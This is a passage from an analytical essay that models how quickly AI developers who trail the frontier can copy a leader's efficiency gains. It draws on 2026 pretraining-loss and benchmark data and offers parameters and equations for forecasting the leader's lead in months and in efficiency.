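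Other units give very different numbers. With the transformer's scaling exponent of 0.093, tripling efficiency each year lowers reducible prediction error by only about 10% a year, and the product is 0.06. Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary zero, so a percentage growth rate would be meaningless and the index can't be used to calculate *g*.

### When the leader changes speed

The leads in the table are steady-state values, which followers and leaders take time to reach. The next table shows what happens after *g* rises tenfold from a starting rate of tripling each year. The first two columns have a constant arrival rate.

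| Months since the change | Ideas add up | Ideas compound | Fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 14 | 22 |
| 7 | 7.4 | 73 | 607 |

To reach a lead of 607, the leader has to improve its efficiency 607-fold in seven months, which may not be possible. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will help with some parts of training more than others and some parts have little room to improve. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can only double. If a spurt at the higher speed ends after improving overall efficiency tenfold, it lasts two and a half months and the lead peaks at 6, 11 or 15, depending on the column.

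The assumption of steady growth is fragile. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress with fixed human labour and compute stays exponential only if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the output of new improvements by exactly 1%. Growth fades if the increase is smaller and accelerates if it is larger. In Gan's simulation, the leader takes about 15 months to complete the first half of the takeoff and three to complete the second, so a follower exactly six months behind would be less than halfway through when the leader finished.

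Recent data suggest that *g* may already have changed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which here was OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give between four and ten times as fast.

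If loss follows a power law and falls seven times as fast, effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) is growing roughly seven times as fast. Putting that whole increase into *g* would raise the steady-state lead in the example to 5.6 if ideas add up and 95 if they compound.

But a sevenfold rise probably overstates the change in 2026, because total progress before then was much faster than the loss figures imply. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period through later stages of training, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that loss leaves these out. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The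 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

The change may also partly reflect a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power together. If the fall since February is spread over those two years as well, the rate is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate. If so, ideas can go unused for a long time inside the company that found them, much as American ideas spread slowly within the United States in Eaton and Kortum's estimates.

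There are measurement problems too. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several difficulties, including that the lowest possible loss is unknown. This affects the conversion to *g*, because a given drop in loss represents more progress when a model is near that minimum.

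Broader measures point to a smaller change. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching break in early 2026, and that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that using them better raises benchmark scores without lowering loss.

METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 11.5 points above Fable 5's score in June. That is about twice the usual pace, though five months is a short time. A doubling therefore seems better supported than a sevenfold rise. With *g* up 1.9-fold, the lead in the example is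 2.2 if ideas add up and 3.4 if they compound.

Even the earlier acceleration depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived, but it found no acceleration on one of its four metrics, which is based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

### Would copying speed up too?

The calculations so far hold the arrival rate of ideas constant while research accelerates. Eaton and Kortum's model also ignores secrecy, since an idea reaches a country at the same rate whether or not its inventor patents it there. In AI, this rate could change, because companies can publish less and rivals can try harder to learn their ideas.

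The last big acceleration gives some idea of what happens to followers when the frontier speeds up. The frontier, as scored by Epoch AI, rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 after, or 2.3 times as fast. The best Chinese model was an average of 6.9 points behind the best American one at the end of 2023 and in mid-2024, and an average of 8.2 points behind at the four half-yearly dates from the end of 2024 to mid-2026. The gap would have more than doubled if the followers had stayed the same number of months behind, but it grew by only about a fifth. Measured in months, the lag fell from about 14 to seven.

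This is encouraging but weak evidence for followers. The data include only two dates before the change, and Chinese developers, who were 28 points behind in mid-2023, were newcomers who might have caught up anyway. The figures also combine the effects of copying with those of the followers' own research. Finally, o1's release showed everyone that reasoning models worked, whereas a leader using AI researchers in secret might never reveal what worked.

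A single idea can take longer to spread between companies than a typical model takes to match. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He asks whether the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reached Anthropic about a year later. Others credit coding agents. If reinforcement learning was the cause, a leading American company needed longer to get the full benefit of one idea than Chinese developers usually need to match a whole model. But Anthropic came within a point of o1 on Epoch AI's scores after ten weeks, so matching a product may take much less time than matching the rate of progress behind it.

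AI could speed up copying most where followers can test things themselves. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data by training models on different data and comparing them. A follower with such researchers might not need a leak to find these improvements. But leaders have good reasons to reveal less. Pachocki wrote that publishing even OpenAI's loss figures took some consideration, because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

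Suppose half of today's copying happens through people, by gossip and staff moves, and half through released models and papers. If AI makes research and the second kind of copying ten times as fast but leaves the first unchanged, total copying becomes 5.5 times as fast. If the leader stops releasing anything, total copying falls to half of today's rate. The half-and-half split is made up, but the results show how much the speed of copying depends on whether the leader keeps releasing its work.

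| What happens to copying when *g* rises tenfold | Ideas add up | Ideas compound |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up tenfold too | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Speeds up 5.5-fold | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Stays the same | 7.4 | 607 |
| Slows by half | 14 | 370,000 |

The last figure is absurd, since it requires more than a year of progress at ten times the present speed. But the order of the rows doesn't depend on that. AI-assisted copying probably raises ε as long as followers have recent models and papers to study, but secrecy could more than cancel the gain.

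In the example, the follower also does no research, but DeepSeek and Moonshot do. If half of a follower's growth came from its own research, the lead with a constant arrival rate and additive ideas would be 1.3 instead of 1.6. After a tenfold rise in *g*, the lead would be 4.2 if the follower's research sped up equally and 7.1 if it didn't, which is almost the same as if the follower did no research. In Gan's model, matching the leader's compute would also help the follower, cutting its catch-up time during a pause from 12 months to 4.4.

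### Choosing parameters for a forecast

A forecaster should simulate the follower month by month instead of using the steady-state formulas. If *A* is the leader's efficiency, *F* the follower's and *r* the growth from the follower's own research, the two versions to run are

ideas add up: dF/dt = ε(A − F) + rF

ideas compound: d ln F/dt = ε(ln A − ln F) + r

The second has the same form as the equation Griffith and colleagues fitted to manufacturing industries.

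| Parameter | Where to get it | Range to try |
|---|---|---|
| Present *g* | Compute needed for a fixed capability, over the whole training process | 2.5-fold to tenfold a year |
| Present lag, *L* | Dates on which followers match the leader on a broad index | 4 to 9 months |
| Share of the follower's growth that comes from copying, *s* | No direct measurement | 20% to 80% |
| Rise in *g* | Benchmarks first, with pretraining loss as a warning sign | 2 to 10 times |
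| Length of the acceleration | No direct measurement | 3 months to 2 years |
| Change in copying speed | Past accelerations and the leader's release policy | From half as fast to the same rise as *g* |

The form of the economists' equations carries over to AI, as does the practice of multiplying the adoption lag by the growth rate. Their arrival rates and adoption lags don't belong in the table.

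The present lag fixes ε, which nobody can observe directly. Own research supplies r = (1 − s)g. The arrival rate that reproduces today's lag is then

ideas add up: ε = s·g / (e^(gL) − 1)

ideas compound: ε = s / L

with *L* in years. Any combination that doesn't start with the right lag should go. The forecaster can then raise *g* for a limited time and change ε and *r* along with it.

For example, if growth is threefold each year and the follower is seven months behind, the leader starts 1.9 times ahead. In this example, the follower copies half of what it needs, and *g* rises fourfold for a year. If the follower's own research also speeds up fourfold and its copying speeds up twofold, the leader ends the year 2.8 times ahead when ideas add up and 3.2 times ahead when they compound. If the follower doesn't speed up at all, the leader ends the year 7 times ahead when ideas add up and 17 times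 ahead when they compound.

The forecast should give the lead in efficiency as well as in months. In the compounding version, the lag shrinks from seven months to about three in the first case. In the second case, it grows only to about eight months, although the leader ends up 17 times ahead in efficiency.
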